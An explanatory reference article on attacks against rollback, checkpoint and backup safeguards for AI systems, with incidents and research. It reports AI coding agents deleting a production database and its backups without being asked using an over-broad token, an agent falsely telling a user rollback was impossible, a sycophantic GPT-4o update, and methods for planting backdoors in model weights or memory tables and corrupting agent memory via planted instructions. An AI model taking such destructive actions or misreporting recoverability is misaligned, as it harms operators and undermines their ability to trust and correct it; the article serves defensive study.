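# Attacks on rollback, checkpoint and fallback safeguards in AI systems

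## What recovery safeguards do and who can compromise them

Recovery safeguards let an operator undo harm to a computer system, or keep working through it, once prevention has failed. For AI systems, the main ones are backups, saved checkpoints of models and agents, rollback to an earlier state, and fallback to another system or to a person. Operators of databases and servers have used the same safeguards for decades, largely to deal with accidents such as disk failures, floods and software bugs. An attacker or an AI agent with wide permissions poses a harder problem, because either may damage the recovery copy along with the original.

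The running example is an invented company that trains a language model to handle supplier invoices. It deploys the model as an agent, a program in which the model calls tools and takes actions over many steps. The agent reads invoices, checks them against orders and sends payments. The company releases an updated model on a Thursday, and by Monday staff notice that it pays invoices the old one would have queried. The company wants to restore the previous model and correct its records, but it still has to pay its suppliers in the meantime.

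### The safeguards and what each contains

A backup is a copy of data or a model that an operator keeps to restore the original after loss or damage. The invoice company copies its payments database every night and keeps a copy of each model it releases.

A model checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), often with the other information needed to resume training. According to *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), ByteDance saves the weights along with the state of the optimiser (the algorithm that works out how to change each weight), the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator, the step count and the schedule that sets how large each change should be.

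The optimiser state is much bigger than the model. With Adam, a common optimiser, it consists of a full-precision copy of the weights plus two running statistics for each weight. At four bytes each, these take twelve bytes per weight, while the working copy of the model takes two. Measured sizes are close to this six-to-one ratio. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 GB of weights and 82 GB of optimiser state for a model with 7 billion weights. It also stresses that training cannot restart properly without the optimiser state. So if the invoice company kept only the 13 GB of weights, it could put the old model back into service but could not resume the training run where it stopped.

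Developers also use checkpoints to move models between training stages and to evaluate them. Over six months on ByteDance's platform, Wan and colleagues counted how often a checkpoint had to fit a new arrangement of processors: 1,870 times to resume pre-training, 13,080 to pass a model to another training stage, and 19,844 for evaluation. Resuming pre-training, whether after a failure or for another reason, thus made up about a twentieth of these cases. Many jobs and people need access to the files, and anyone who alters one may affect all the work that starts from it.

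An agent checkpoint is a saved copy of some of an AI agent's working state, such as its conversation, files or running processes. How much it covers varies by product. According to *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, by the coding platform Replit, a checkpoint there captures project files, configuration, the conversation, the agent's memory of the project and the contents of the database. But rolling back doesn't restore the database unless the user asks, and the live production database needs a separate procedure. Anthropic documents a narrower design for its coding agent Claude Code, which makes a checkpoint at every user prompt, keeps file snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints and cannot undo file changes made through shell commands. A checkpoint's recovery boundary is the part of the system's state that it restores.

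Rollback means returning a system to an earlier saved state, called the rollback point. The invoice company can redeploy the model it was running on Wednesday. It can also restore earlier copies of the agent's files and notes, since the current ones may contain supplier approvals that the faulty version wrote. Restoring a checkpoint cannot reverse the payments that went out over the weekend, because they are external effects, which are changes the agent made outside its recovery boundary.

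A fallback is the system, rule or person that takes over when the main AI system fails or its operator judges it unsafe. Here it might be a simple program that pays only invoices that exactly match an order, while a clerk handles the rest. A fallback keeps the service running but does not repair the damage already done. The rollback does that, and the company will probably need the fallback until the rollback is finished.

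### How much may be lost, and for how long

NIST, the US standards agency, explains two targets for recovery in its contingency planning guide for federal information systems. The recovery point objective is the point in time before a disruption to which an organisation must be able to recover its data, so it determines how much recent work may be lost. The recovery time objective is the longest a system may stay unavailable before the effects on other systems and on the organisation's work become unacceptable. It must fit within the maximum tolerable downtime, the total outage that the system's owner will accept.

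Suppose the invoice company copies its database at midnight and loses the database at five in the afternoon. It loses seventeen hours of records. If it can tolerate losing only one hour, it needs to make a copy at least every hour. If suppliers will tolerate two days without payments, and checking the restored records takes one day, the company has at most one day to restore them.

The same arithmetic applies to model training, where the scale leaves less margin. Maurya and colleagues cite the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which ran on about 16,000 processors for 54 days and failed every 2.8 hours on average. If a run like that saved its state once a day, it would almost never reach the next save before failing. Saving also takes time, and Wan and colleagues report an average of 200 seconds to store a checkpoint of a 175-billion-weight model. Rollback is also useful when training becomes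 unstable and the model's error suddenly jumps. Maurya and colleagues call rollback followed by adjustments the most viable correction.

Both objectives rest on the unstated assumption that the newest copy is good. The invoice company might have a recovery point objective of one hour and copy everything hourly, but it would still have to go back to Wednesday and lose several days of data, because every copy since Thursday contains the faulty model's work.

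### A rollback in practice: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts, with dates, how the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

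OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It monitored early usage for two days and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's message, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the old model back first, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

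Restoration therefore took about one day. OpenAI spent the four days before that releasing the model, noticing the fault and deciding what to do. Earlier checks had not helped much. Offline tests looked good, and users seemed to like the model in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare reactions. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because the other results were good. It suspects that several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

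This was a fairly easy rollback. OpenAI still had the previous model and did not mention any tampering with it in its account. The fault had arrived with a release whose date was known, so the rollback point was clear. But restoring the old model could not undo the effects of advice that people had already acted on.

### What recovery depends on

If any of those advantages is missing, the rollback becomes harder or fails. The table below lists seven conditions, five for the saved state and two for the fallback, and one way each could fail at the invoice company. The grouping is original to this reference and does not come from a published standard.

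| Condition | How it could fail at the invoice company |
|---|---|
| The saved state exists | The company kept only one model file, and the update overwrote it |
| It is unaltered since approval (integrity) | Someone changed the stored weights after the release team had approved them |
| It is the current approved version, not an older genuine one (freshness) | The restore brings back last year's model, with a flaw that the company has since fixed |
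| It predates the compromise or fault (a clean rollback point) | Wednesday's model had already learned from falsified invoices |
| It is safe to resume from | The restored records list Friday's payment as still due, and the agent pays it again |
| The fallback is reachable | The simple payment program needs a login service that is down for the same reason as the agent |
| The fallback is no less safe than what it replaces | The simple program skips a fraud check that the agent used to run |

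Each condition can fail while the other six hold. A model file may match its approved version bit for bit and still be harmful if the harm was introduced before approval. A successful restore doesn't guarantee a secure recovery either. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports security failures after rollbacks in which every checkpoint was intact.

An older copy is more likely to predate the fault, but it is also more likely to bring back problems the company has already solved. A system that refused every old version would be safe from outdated models but could never roll back. Someone therefore has to decide which older versions are still approved for recovery, preferably before a failure occurs.

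### Who or what can break these conditions

The threat that a source of compromise poses to recovery depends mainly on what it can access. In a computer system, that access depends largely on the principal, which is the identity and permissions under which a person or program acts.

**An outside attacker** starts without control of any principal inside the company. The attacker can steal a credential, such as an administrator's password or an access key, and gain its owner's access. Failing that, the attacker can plant something harmful in material the company takes in itself, such as a public model file, training data or an invoice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that an attacker who can influence an AI agent gains a capable actor already inside the target. Because the agent reads incoming invoices, an outsider with no password may be able to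 use the agent's permissions.

**An insider** has legitimate access from the start. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes employees and contractors who could misuse, steal or maliciously modify a developer's internal models. The guide also notes that staff and the internal models they use often have access to training infrastructure, safety tests, model weights and security controls, which include much of what recovery depends on. At a small firm, one engineer may save the checkpoints, manage the backups and approve the releases, and so could break nearly every condition in the table without any hacking. An insider may also know how long the company keeps its copies, and therefore how long to wait for the clean ones to be deleted.

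**An AI agent acting with its own permissions** can reach whatever its principal allows, whether it is following an attacker's planted instruction, pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or making a mistake in an ordinary task. Delaney and colleagues treat AI misbehaviour as a threat separate from insiders, citing examples such as models that try to copy out their own weights or sabotage the training of their successors. *AI Security Priorities* describes AI misbehaviour as a combination of older threats, because an agent has an insider's broad access and can act at an outsider's scale. The invoice agent needs permission to send payments. If the same account can also delete database snapshots, perhaps because that was quicker to set up, the backups depend on the agent behaving safely. The remedy is isolation, which means keeping recovery copies and controls beyond the permissions of whatever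 might damage them.

**A faulty process** can damage whatever it writes to, without any intent. A backup job with a bug can replace good copies with bad ones at every scheduled run for weeks. Training has a subtler version called silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware returns a wrong result without raising an alarm, and the training run uses it as if it were right. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the developers of Google's Gemini models that such events could affect training at Gemini's scale every one to two weeks.

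Xia and colleagues flipped random bits during the training of two small language models to see which errors last. Most errors in the forward pass, the stage in which the model computes its output, caused a visible jump in the training loss (the measure of the model's error) that later training gradually reduced. Errors in the queries and keys, the values that determine how strongly each word in a text draws on the others, barely moved the loss at the time but left the largest deviation at the end of the run. The bit flips were artificial and rather dense, and the two models had only 124 and 135 million weights, so the result is better evidence about which errors persist than about how often they occur. Real defects look less regular than these bit flips. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared unhealthy machines with healthy ones and found that errors occurred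 unevenly over time and in different patterns from one machine to the next.

A checkpoint saved after such an error can pass an integrity check, because nobody has changed the file since the training run wrote it. The engineers also have no intruder to look for, and there may be no spike in the loss to help them identify the last good checkpoint.

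## Deleting the backups, and how isolation prevents it

A backup in another building will usually survive a disk failure or fire that destroys the original, but distance doesn't protect it from a person or program with permission to delete it. If the invoice agent's account can delete both the payments database and its nightly copies, the company could lose all the copies through that account, wherever they are stored.

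Adding copies stops helping much if one account can delete them all, as some invented figures show. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of being destroyed by accident in a given year, and the accidents are independent. The chance of losing all n copies is 0.05^n, which is 5% for one copy, 0.25% for two and about 0.01% for three. Now suppose one account can delete every copy and has a 2% chance each year of being stolen or misused. The chance of losing everything becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05^n. That is 6.9% with one copy, 2.2% with two and 2.0% with three, and adding more copies never brings it below 2%.

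Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's data and demand payment for the key. A victim with working backups can refuse to pay, so the gangs have a good reason to look for an account that can delete the backups. In a 2025 survey by Veeam, 89% of the organisations attacked said the attackers had targeted their backup repositories. Veeam sells backup software and benefits from alarming numbers, and "targeted" includes failed attempts. An AI agent can do the same damage without intending to target the backups.

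### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the loss of the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on, to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. As Techzine reported, the agent was working in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a problem with credentials. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk, at the cloud company Railway.

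The agent needed permission from Railway to do this, and it found an API token, which works like a password for programs, on the developer's machine. Railway offers tokens that cover a single project, a workspace or a whole account. PocketOS had meant this one for a limited job, but it covered the whole account. In Railway's own report on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab concedes that the company's setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

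One call to Railway's API then deleted the volume, which turned out to hold the production database. Crane, who posts as lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that it took nine seconds. He asked the agent for an explanation. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) quotes the reply. According to the reply, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but the token would have allowed the call whatever the reason.

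Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Railway's documentation page *Backups* describes daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly ones kept for 27 and monthly ones kept for 89, and customers can combine the schedules. It also lists as a known limitation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A customer could therefore use all three schedules and still lose every copy to one call. The newest backup that Crane could find elsewhere was three months old.

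### What PocketOS got back

The first reports came out before the recovery and described the loss as permanent. Jacobs wrote that only the three-month-old backup was usable and that Crane was spending hours with customers, piecing bookings together from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Abdelwahab later said that Railway had recovered the database and that the customer was back up "with all their data". Crane also announced the recovery, in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), which described the restoration as "apparently in full". Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) that the restore took 30 minutes once they were in touch.

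However, one later report, The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds*, says that a three-month gap remained after the recovery. Crane had described the same gap before the restore but did not mention it when he announced the recovery, so The Deep Dive may have repeated an outdated detail. Full recovery is better supported, although it rests on statements by the two companies involved.

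The data seems to have come from what Railway calls disaster backups. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps these offsite for every customer, whatever backups the customer has set up, in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. He also says the API call had made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests that some may have survived too. Either way, PocketOS recovered because there was a copy that nobody could delete using the token.

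PocketOS could not reach that copy either. The agent deleted the volume on a Friday afternoon, and Cooper stepped in on Sunday evening. The restore was quick, but the company had spent two days without its data, mostly waiting for someone at Railway who could help. A company that plans its recovery around a provider's private copy is relying on the provider to offer it. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a user who had lost a volume on 13 April asked whether Railway had any snapshot or backup of its own. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway's staff therefore already knew about this difference when that user lost the volume, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own.

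### Other reported losses

In the best-known earlier case, the recovery copy survived and the customer could use it himself. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor source on whether the mistake can be undone, so the operator should check the storage system directly.

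In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* because the finished edit had disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relays a claim by the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the season. TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that TV4's programme director did not rule out AI involvement. The claim that an AI agent deleted the season is therefore unproven.

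Nobody seems to dispute that the backup failed. Mastiff still had the raw footage, so it can edit the season again, but the premiere has moved from 22 November to some time in 2027. A developer that lost its model's weights but kept the training data would be in a similar position. It could train the model again if it had the time and money, but the new model would probably be slightly different.

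A smaller case shows how a recovery copy can sit inside the folder it is supposed to protect. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* recounts a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 project files in 103 seconds. While rebuilding a copy of the project, the agent wrote a cleanup script that followed links from the copy into the real files. The script also damaged the project's Git folder, which holds the version history. Git can normally restore a deleted file, but the developer had not been sending the history to another machine. The claim comes from a Reddit post that its writer has since deleted. If the script ran as a shell command, Claude Code's own checkpoints would not have covered the damage either.

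### An experiment with separate storage

These incidents suggest that separation matters, but each also involved other failures. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested separation on its own. They studied agents that run on a user's computer and keep files that influence their later behaviour, such as memories of past sessions, standing instructions and configuration. The paper calls these files self-state. An agent needs permission to write to some of them to do its job, so an attacker who plants instructions in a document the agent reads may get it to corrupt its own memory without breaking any access rule. The researchers assumed the agent had been compromised in this way and asked what the operating system could do about it.

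Each recovery test took a snapshot of the agent's workspace, made one legitimate change, corrupted the files and then tried to restore them. The snapshot was stored either under the agent's own user account or under a separate principal whose files the agent could not write to. In half the cases, the attack also destroyed any backups it could reach.

| Where the backup was stored | Attack corrupts the files | Attack also destroys reachable backups |
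|---|---|---|
| Under the agent's own account | Restored | Backup destroyed, restore failed |
| Under a separate principal | Restored | Restored |

Every successful restore reproduced the original files byte for byte, and the restored files passed a separate check that they worked. The researchers then ran eight more attacks against the protected storage, covering memory, instructions and configuration as well as several kinds of file operation, and the restore succeeded every time.

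An agent can delete whatever its account has permission to delete, so in one sense the outcome was certain from the start. The more useful finding, in the middle column, is that both designs passed the test with ordinary corruption. A company that checked its backups by damaging a file and restoring it would therefore not notice that the first design was unsafe. Its test would also have to include an attempt to destroy the backups using the agent's own permissions.

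Each restore also erased the legitimate change that the researchers had included in the test after the snapshot. To see how much a rollback might erase in practice, they counted changes to self-state in 236 ordinary sessions. The median session changed one item. Coding sessions changed 0.15 items on average and system operations sessions 2.09, so the potential loss depends heavily on the kind of work. Chen and colleagues warn against multiplying these figures to estimate losses over longer periods, because several sessions may change the same file.

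### Why blocking and detection are not enough

It would be better to prevent the harmful change. Chen and colleagues tested five controls for protecting an agent's memory file, each against six ways of altering or removing the file. Making the file read-only while the agent's account still owned it stopped three of the six. The agent could still restore its own write permission, delete the file or replace it. Giving ownership to the administrator's account also prevented the permission change, but the agent could still delete or replace the file because those actions depend on permissions for the folder, not the file.

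The strictest controls were an immutable flag on the file and the Linux security systems AppArmor and Landlock. Each stopped all six operations but also rejected an update that the operator had approved. None of the five controls blocked every route while still letting the agent do its job.

In the paper's notation, π(x) is everything a control can observe about an operation x, such as the account, the file and the type of change. Suppose π(a) = π(ℓ) for an attack a and a legitimate update ℓ. A control that decides only from what it observes must then allow both or block both. At the invoice company, the agent might save a note that a supplier has new bank details. The operating system observes the same account writing a similar amount of text to the same file, whether the supplier or a fraudster sent the details.

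Detection has the same difficulty. Nine detectors were tested on 55 attacks and 60 harmless sessions, and the table shows results for five of the detectors. Some detectors could assess only 23 of the attacks, because they needed a file write that measurably changed the file's size.

| Detector and what it looks for | Attacks it could assess | Attacks it caught | False alarms in 60 harmless sessions |
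|---|---|---|---|
| STIDE: unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 | 55 | 58 |
| AIDE: files that differ before and after | 55 | 52 | 32 |
| Falco: rules about changes to self-state files | 55 | 43 | 21 |
| Statistical model of write size and timing for each kind of work | 23 | 20 | 7 |
| CART: a decision tree trained on similar features | 23 | 15 | 3 |

STIDE caught every attack, but rolling back at each of its alarms would have undone almost every harmless session. AIDE raised false alarms on all 32 harmless sessions that changed a self-state file and no others, so it was detecting changes, not attacks. CART raised few false alarms but caught only 15 of the 55 attacks (27%), with those it could not assess counted as misses. Logs reliably showed who had changed which file, but did so equally for attacks and matching harmless runs.

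The tests were narrow. They all ran on Linux with one lightweight agent program modelled on the open-source agent OpenClaw, and the blocking tests involved a single memory file. The 60 harmless sessions came from only 20 scenarios. In 35 of the attacks the researchers got the model to make the change, and in the other 20 they made it directly under the agent's account. They expect the trade-off to hold on Windows and macOS but do not expect the same figures. They also assumed that the backup system was trustworthy and that someone already knew which snapshot to restore, though choosing a snapshot can be harder than restoring it.

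### Separating the accounts

A separate account is useful only if the agent cannot obtain its credentials. In practice, an agent has the permissions of every password and token it can read. The token at PocketOS belonged to a different job, but it was in a file the agent could open. To check whether its backups are isolated, the invoice company should search the agent's machine for credentials as well as review the permissions it meant to give the agent.

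Isolation also depends on whether the production system sends its backups or the backup system fetches them. If production sends them, it needs an account on the backup store, and that account should be able to add copies but not change or delete them. If the backup system fetches them, production needs no access to the store. However, the backup system then needs permission to read production, so anyone who takes it over can read everything it copies.

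Even permission to add copies can be dangerous if the store keeps a fixed number. Suppose the invoice company keeps the latest 30 copies and discards the oldest whenever a new one arrives. Anyone who can add 30 worthless copies can push out all the good ones without deleting anything. Keeping copies for a fixed time avoids this, as long as the store doesn't run out of space. Deleting the only key to an encrypted backup also makes the backup useless, so the key needs the same isolation as the data.

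### Storage that refuses or delays deletion

Immutable storage prevents even authorised users from changing or deleting a backup for a period that the operator sets when saving it. This protects the backup from an attacker with a stolen administrator's password and from an agent holding a token as broad as the one at PocketOS.

The strength of the protection depends on who can remove the lock. Amazon's S3 storage service offers two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock. In compliance mode, nobody can override it before the retention period ends, including the account owner, although closing the account still deletes the data. If a company runs its own storage, whoever controls the underlying machine may be able to erase the disks or change the clock that determines when the lock expires.

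The lock also has to last longer than it takes to discover an attack and respond. Suppose the invoice company locks each copy for seven days, and an attacker begins altering supplier records ten days before anyone notices. The last copy made before the attack is already unlocked, and the attacker may have deleted it. The copies still under lock all contain altered records, because immutable storage doesn't check the data it preserves.

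Delayed deletion is a milder measure. The system accepts the request and hides the data but waits before erasing it, so the owner can change their mind. Railway already waited 48 hours when customers deleted volumes in its dashboard. That safeguard didn't cover the older API route that the PocketOS agent used, which deleted the same data without a delay. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to that route, as announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026), and Abdelwahab says that the company also delayed deletion of the backups.

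With this change, Crane could probably have undone the deletion himself within minutes. But the delay helps only if the owner notices the deletion in time. If the invoice agent deleted a volume on Friday evening, the 48 hours would run out on Sunday evening, before the staff returned on Monday. The company needs an alert that reaches a person at the weekend and that the agent cannot switch off. The delay also does not help if the same account can skip it by emptying the recycle bin. And it applies only to deletion, so it does not protect records that an agent overwrites with wrong ones.

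### Approval by a second person

Some systems carry out a destructive request only after a second person has approved it with their own credentials. This stops a lone rogue employee, an attacker with one stolen password, or an agent acting for one user. After the incident, Crane similarly asked that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, suggesting typing the volume's name or approval by text message or email.

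Some of those suggestions are much stronger than others. An agent can type the name of a volume as easily as a person can, so requiring the name mostly protects against people's careless clicks. An email works only if the agent has no access to the mailbox, and many companies give agents that access. The second approval has to come from a device or account the agent cannot access.

People can also approve things they should refuse. An approver who sees thirty routine requests a day may stop reading them, and an attacker can describe a harmful deletion as routine maintenance. Two employees may collude. In a small firm, one person may hold both accounts, which removes the protection. The approval rule has to cover every action with the same effect as deletion, such as shortening the retention period or destroying an encryption key. It also slows legitimate work, so it suits rare actions like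 removing a backup better than the hundreds of file changes an agent makes in an ordinary day.

### Offline copies

An offline copy sits on a tape or disk that is not connected to any computer. No password or software flaw lets anyone delete it remotely, so it is the strongest of these defences against an agent or an outside attacker. It is still vulnerable while it is connected to write a new copy, and anyone who can enter the room where it is kept can take or destroy it. Tapes and disks also fail with age.

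The main drawback of offline backups is that they may be out of date. A company that connects its offline disk once a week may lose up to a week of records. The problem is greater in AI training. At the fourteen bytes per weight described earlier, a full checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 5.7 terabytes, and a training run of that size may fail every few hours, so restoring from an offline disk each time would be impractical. Developers can use connected storage for these frequent restarts and save offline copies less often, for instance of each released model and of a few points in a long run. If they had to fall back on an offline copy, they would lose more work, but not the whole run.

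### Restoration drills

None of these measures shows that a copy works. A backup job may have skipped a file or failed for months without anyone noticing, or the only person with the decryption key may have left. In a restoration drill, staff restore a copy in a separate environment and check the result. TV4 has not explained how the backup of its show failed, but a drill would have given staff a good chance to find the fault before the edit disappeared.

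The right check depends on what the copy is for. For the payments database, the invoice company could compare totals with its bank statements. For a released model, it could load the weights, run a fixed set of invoices through them, and compare the answers with those recorded at release. A checkpoint meant for resuming training needs a further test, because the weights may load perfectly even if the optimiser state is missing. The engineers would discover this only by continuing the training for a few steps.

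A drill also shows how long recovery would realistically take, including the hours spent finding the right person and getting access. That total would have mattered more than the restore time at PocketOS, where the restore took half an hour but the outage lasted two days. Staff should run the drill without using the systems they are pretending to have lost, such as the company's login service.

Some products make it difficult to practise a restore in a completely separate environment. According to Railway's documentation, customers can restore a backup only into the same project and environment it came from, so to practise elsewhere they would have to export the data some other way. The restore does create a new volume and keep the old one, and nothing goes live until the customer approves it.

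A successful restore drill is evidence only that one copy worked on the day of the test. An attacker can still destroy that copy the following week if the permissions allow it. A drill may also fail to reveal a hidden change in the data or model. Dealing with such changes depends partly on signatures and partly on choosing how far back to restore.

### Model weights and the risk of theft

Keeping more copies in more places makes a developer less likely to lose a model, but it also gives a thief more places to steal it from. The same is true of any confidential data, but the conflict is especially serious for model weights because they hold the result of an expensive training run in files that may be small enough to carry. The model with 7 billion weights mentioned earlier takes up about 13 GB. A thief with suitable hardware and software can run a stolen model immediately. The developer can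 retrain a lost model, at great expense, but cannot get a stolen one back.

We can extend the earlier arithmetic to show the trade-off. We keep the 5% yearly chance of losing each copy, ignore the shared account, and add a 1% chance that someone steals each copy. With n independent copies, the chance that someone steals at least one is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Number of copies | Chance of losing them all | Chance that someone steals at least one |
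|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The second copy lowers the risk of loss by 4.75 percentage points and raises the risk of theft by about one, so it is worth having unless theft would be nearly five times as bad as loss. The third copy lowers the risk of loss by only about 0.24 points and again adds about one point of theft risk, so it is worth having only if loss would be more than four times as bad as theft. The real probabilities are unknown and the copies are rarely independent, but it is still likely that the first extra copy provides most of the added protection against loss and that each further copy adds about as much risk of theft as the last.

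The defences against deletion do little to stop theft. Immutable storage prevents a file from being deleted but still lets an authorised user read it, which is all a thief needs, so the company has to restrict reading separately. The account that saves new copies doesn't need permission to read old ones, and a restore can require a second person's approval. The invoice agent doesn't need to read the stored weights at all, and denying it access also guards against a model that tries to copy itself out.

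Storing the weights and the optimiser state separately doesn't solve the problem either. Adam's optimiser state contains its own copy of the weights, so both files need the same protection.

Encryption helps more, since a stolen copy is useless without the key. The developer can then keep several encrypted copies and focus on protecting the key, which is tiny. But the key presents the same conflict, because a single copy is easy to lose and every extra copy is another thing to steal. A common solution is to split the key into shares so that, for example, any two of three can rebuild it. With the same invented probabilities for each share, the chance of losing at least two is about 0.7% and the chance of someone stealing at least two is about 0.03%, both lower than for a single key. This works only if different people hold the shares under separate accounts. Encryption also leaves the running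 model exposed, because the weights are normally decrypted in the memory of the machines that use them.

Immutability and secrecy can conflict. If the company discovers that one of its storage sites is insecure, it will want to remove the weights at once, but the immutability lock will prevent it from deleting them. If the copy at that site is encrypted, the company can destroy the key to that copy instead. However, an attacker who gained permission to destroy the key could destroy the backup the same way.

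## How saved model checkpoints are altered

Immutable storage preserves any tampering or errors already in a checkpoint. An attacker may have edited the weights or hidden code in the file, or faulty hardware may have put wrong numbers into the model.

### From the training cluster to storage and back

A large training cluster usually holds several copies of the model, called replicas. Each replica processes different data, and the machines average the results so that every replica makes the same update and stays identical to the others. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how such a cluster saves and restores checkpoints. Poolside, a coding-model company, trained the larger of the report's two models on 6,144 processors. Each machine in one replica writes part of the checkpoint to Amazon's S3 storage. After a failure, one replica fetches the checkpoint and sends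 the weights to all the others.

A checkpoint can go wrong at every stage. During training, a processor may miscalculate, or poisoned data may teach the model something harmful. The software that saves the checkpoint may then write the wrong values. Poolside found that its software had changed the numerical precision of some optimiser settings on one replica but not on the others, which caused a slow drift. *Orion* (2026), on training models with the Neural Engine in Apple's chips, reports a worse bug. When a checkpoint's layout differed from the expected one, the file writer produced garbage, and the weights then loaded without an error message. The project now checks for infinities and other invalid values after loading, but that wouldn't catch a wrong number that looks plausible.

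Once a checkpoint file is in storage, anyone with permission to write there can replace it. The software that loads the file may run code hidden in it. Because one replica supplies all the others, a changed file reaches every machine. Poolside regularly compares hashes (short fingerprints computed from the data) of the replicas' weights, but the hashes would match if every replica had received the same bad weights.

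Training then continues from whatever it loaded, and the next save includes the change.

### Changed weights

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. For example, an attacker could edit the invoice model to approve any invoice with a certain reference number. If the staff then test the model on 1,000 old invoices that don't have that number, it gives the same answers as before. Even if the number appeared by chance in one invoice in 100,000, the test would have only a 1% chance of including it, and one wrong answer would lower the score by 0.1 percentage points.

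Until 2021, researchers mostly created backdoors by poisoning, which means corrupting the training data or code. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) showed that an attacker could instead add a backdoor by editing the weights of a finished model, without the original training data. They tested image classifiers with four network architectures on four datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday objects and faces). The backdoor worked on at least 96% of images that contained the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 3%.

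Accuracy held up because a trained network has a lot of spare capacity. Hong and colleagues found that interfering with any one of about 90% of the filters in an image network reduced accuracy by less than 5%. A filter that hardly matters for ordinary images can respond to a trigger without affecting much else.

These were small image models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current language models. The argument about defences is more relevant to them. Hong and colleagues expect no complete defence, because an attacker who knows how a detector works can adjust the edits to avoid it. They compare the problem to automatically finding malicious code in a compiled program.

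Weight editing may also leave no sign in the training data, which is why Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, treat it as a separate class of attack from data poisoning. The invoice company could audit every training example and find nothing. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, because some of these backdoors survive fine-tuning and compression.

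An attacker can also change the weights after the model is loaded. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that flip single bits in the memory of the machine running the model. Reloading a sound checkpoint would normally undo the change. But in one version, the attacker first prepares the stored model so that it behaves normally until a single bit flips, and reloading that model restores the weakness.

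### A backdoor in a language model's memory

Some recent language models store part of their knowledge in large tables of learned numbers. Short sequences of words in the input determine which rows the model looks up. The model then converts these rows into a form it can use. A gate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they affect the rest of the computation. The tables can be kept in cheaper storage than the main weights because the model needs only a few rows at a time.

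Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked in *BADENGRAM* whether an attacker could hide a backdoor entirely in this memory component, without changing any other weights. In their scenario, the attacker alters the memory component of an openly released model and distributes the altered model to other users.

The researchers first used a model with 14 million weights that chose one of five tools. The altered model made the attacker's choice 96.6% of the time when the trigger was present and 0.1% of the time when it was absent. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 99.6%. Two tests showed that the backdoor in this small model was entirely in the memory component. When the researchers replaced the retrieved values with the original ones, the attack succeeded only 0.15% of the time, even with the trigger still in the input. When they fed the altered memory's output into the clean model, the attack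 again succeeded 96.6% of the time.

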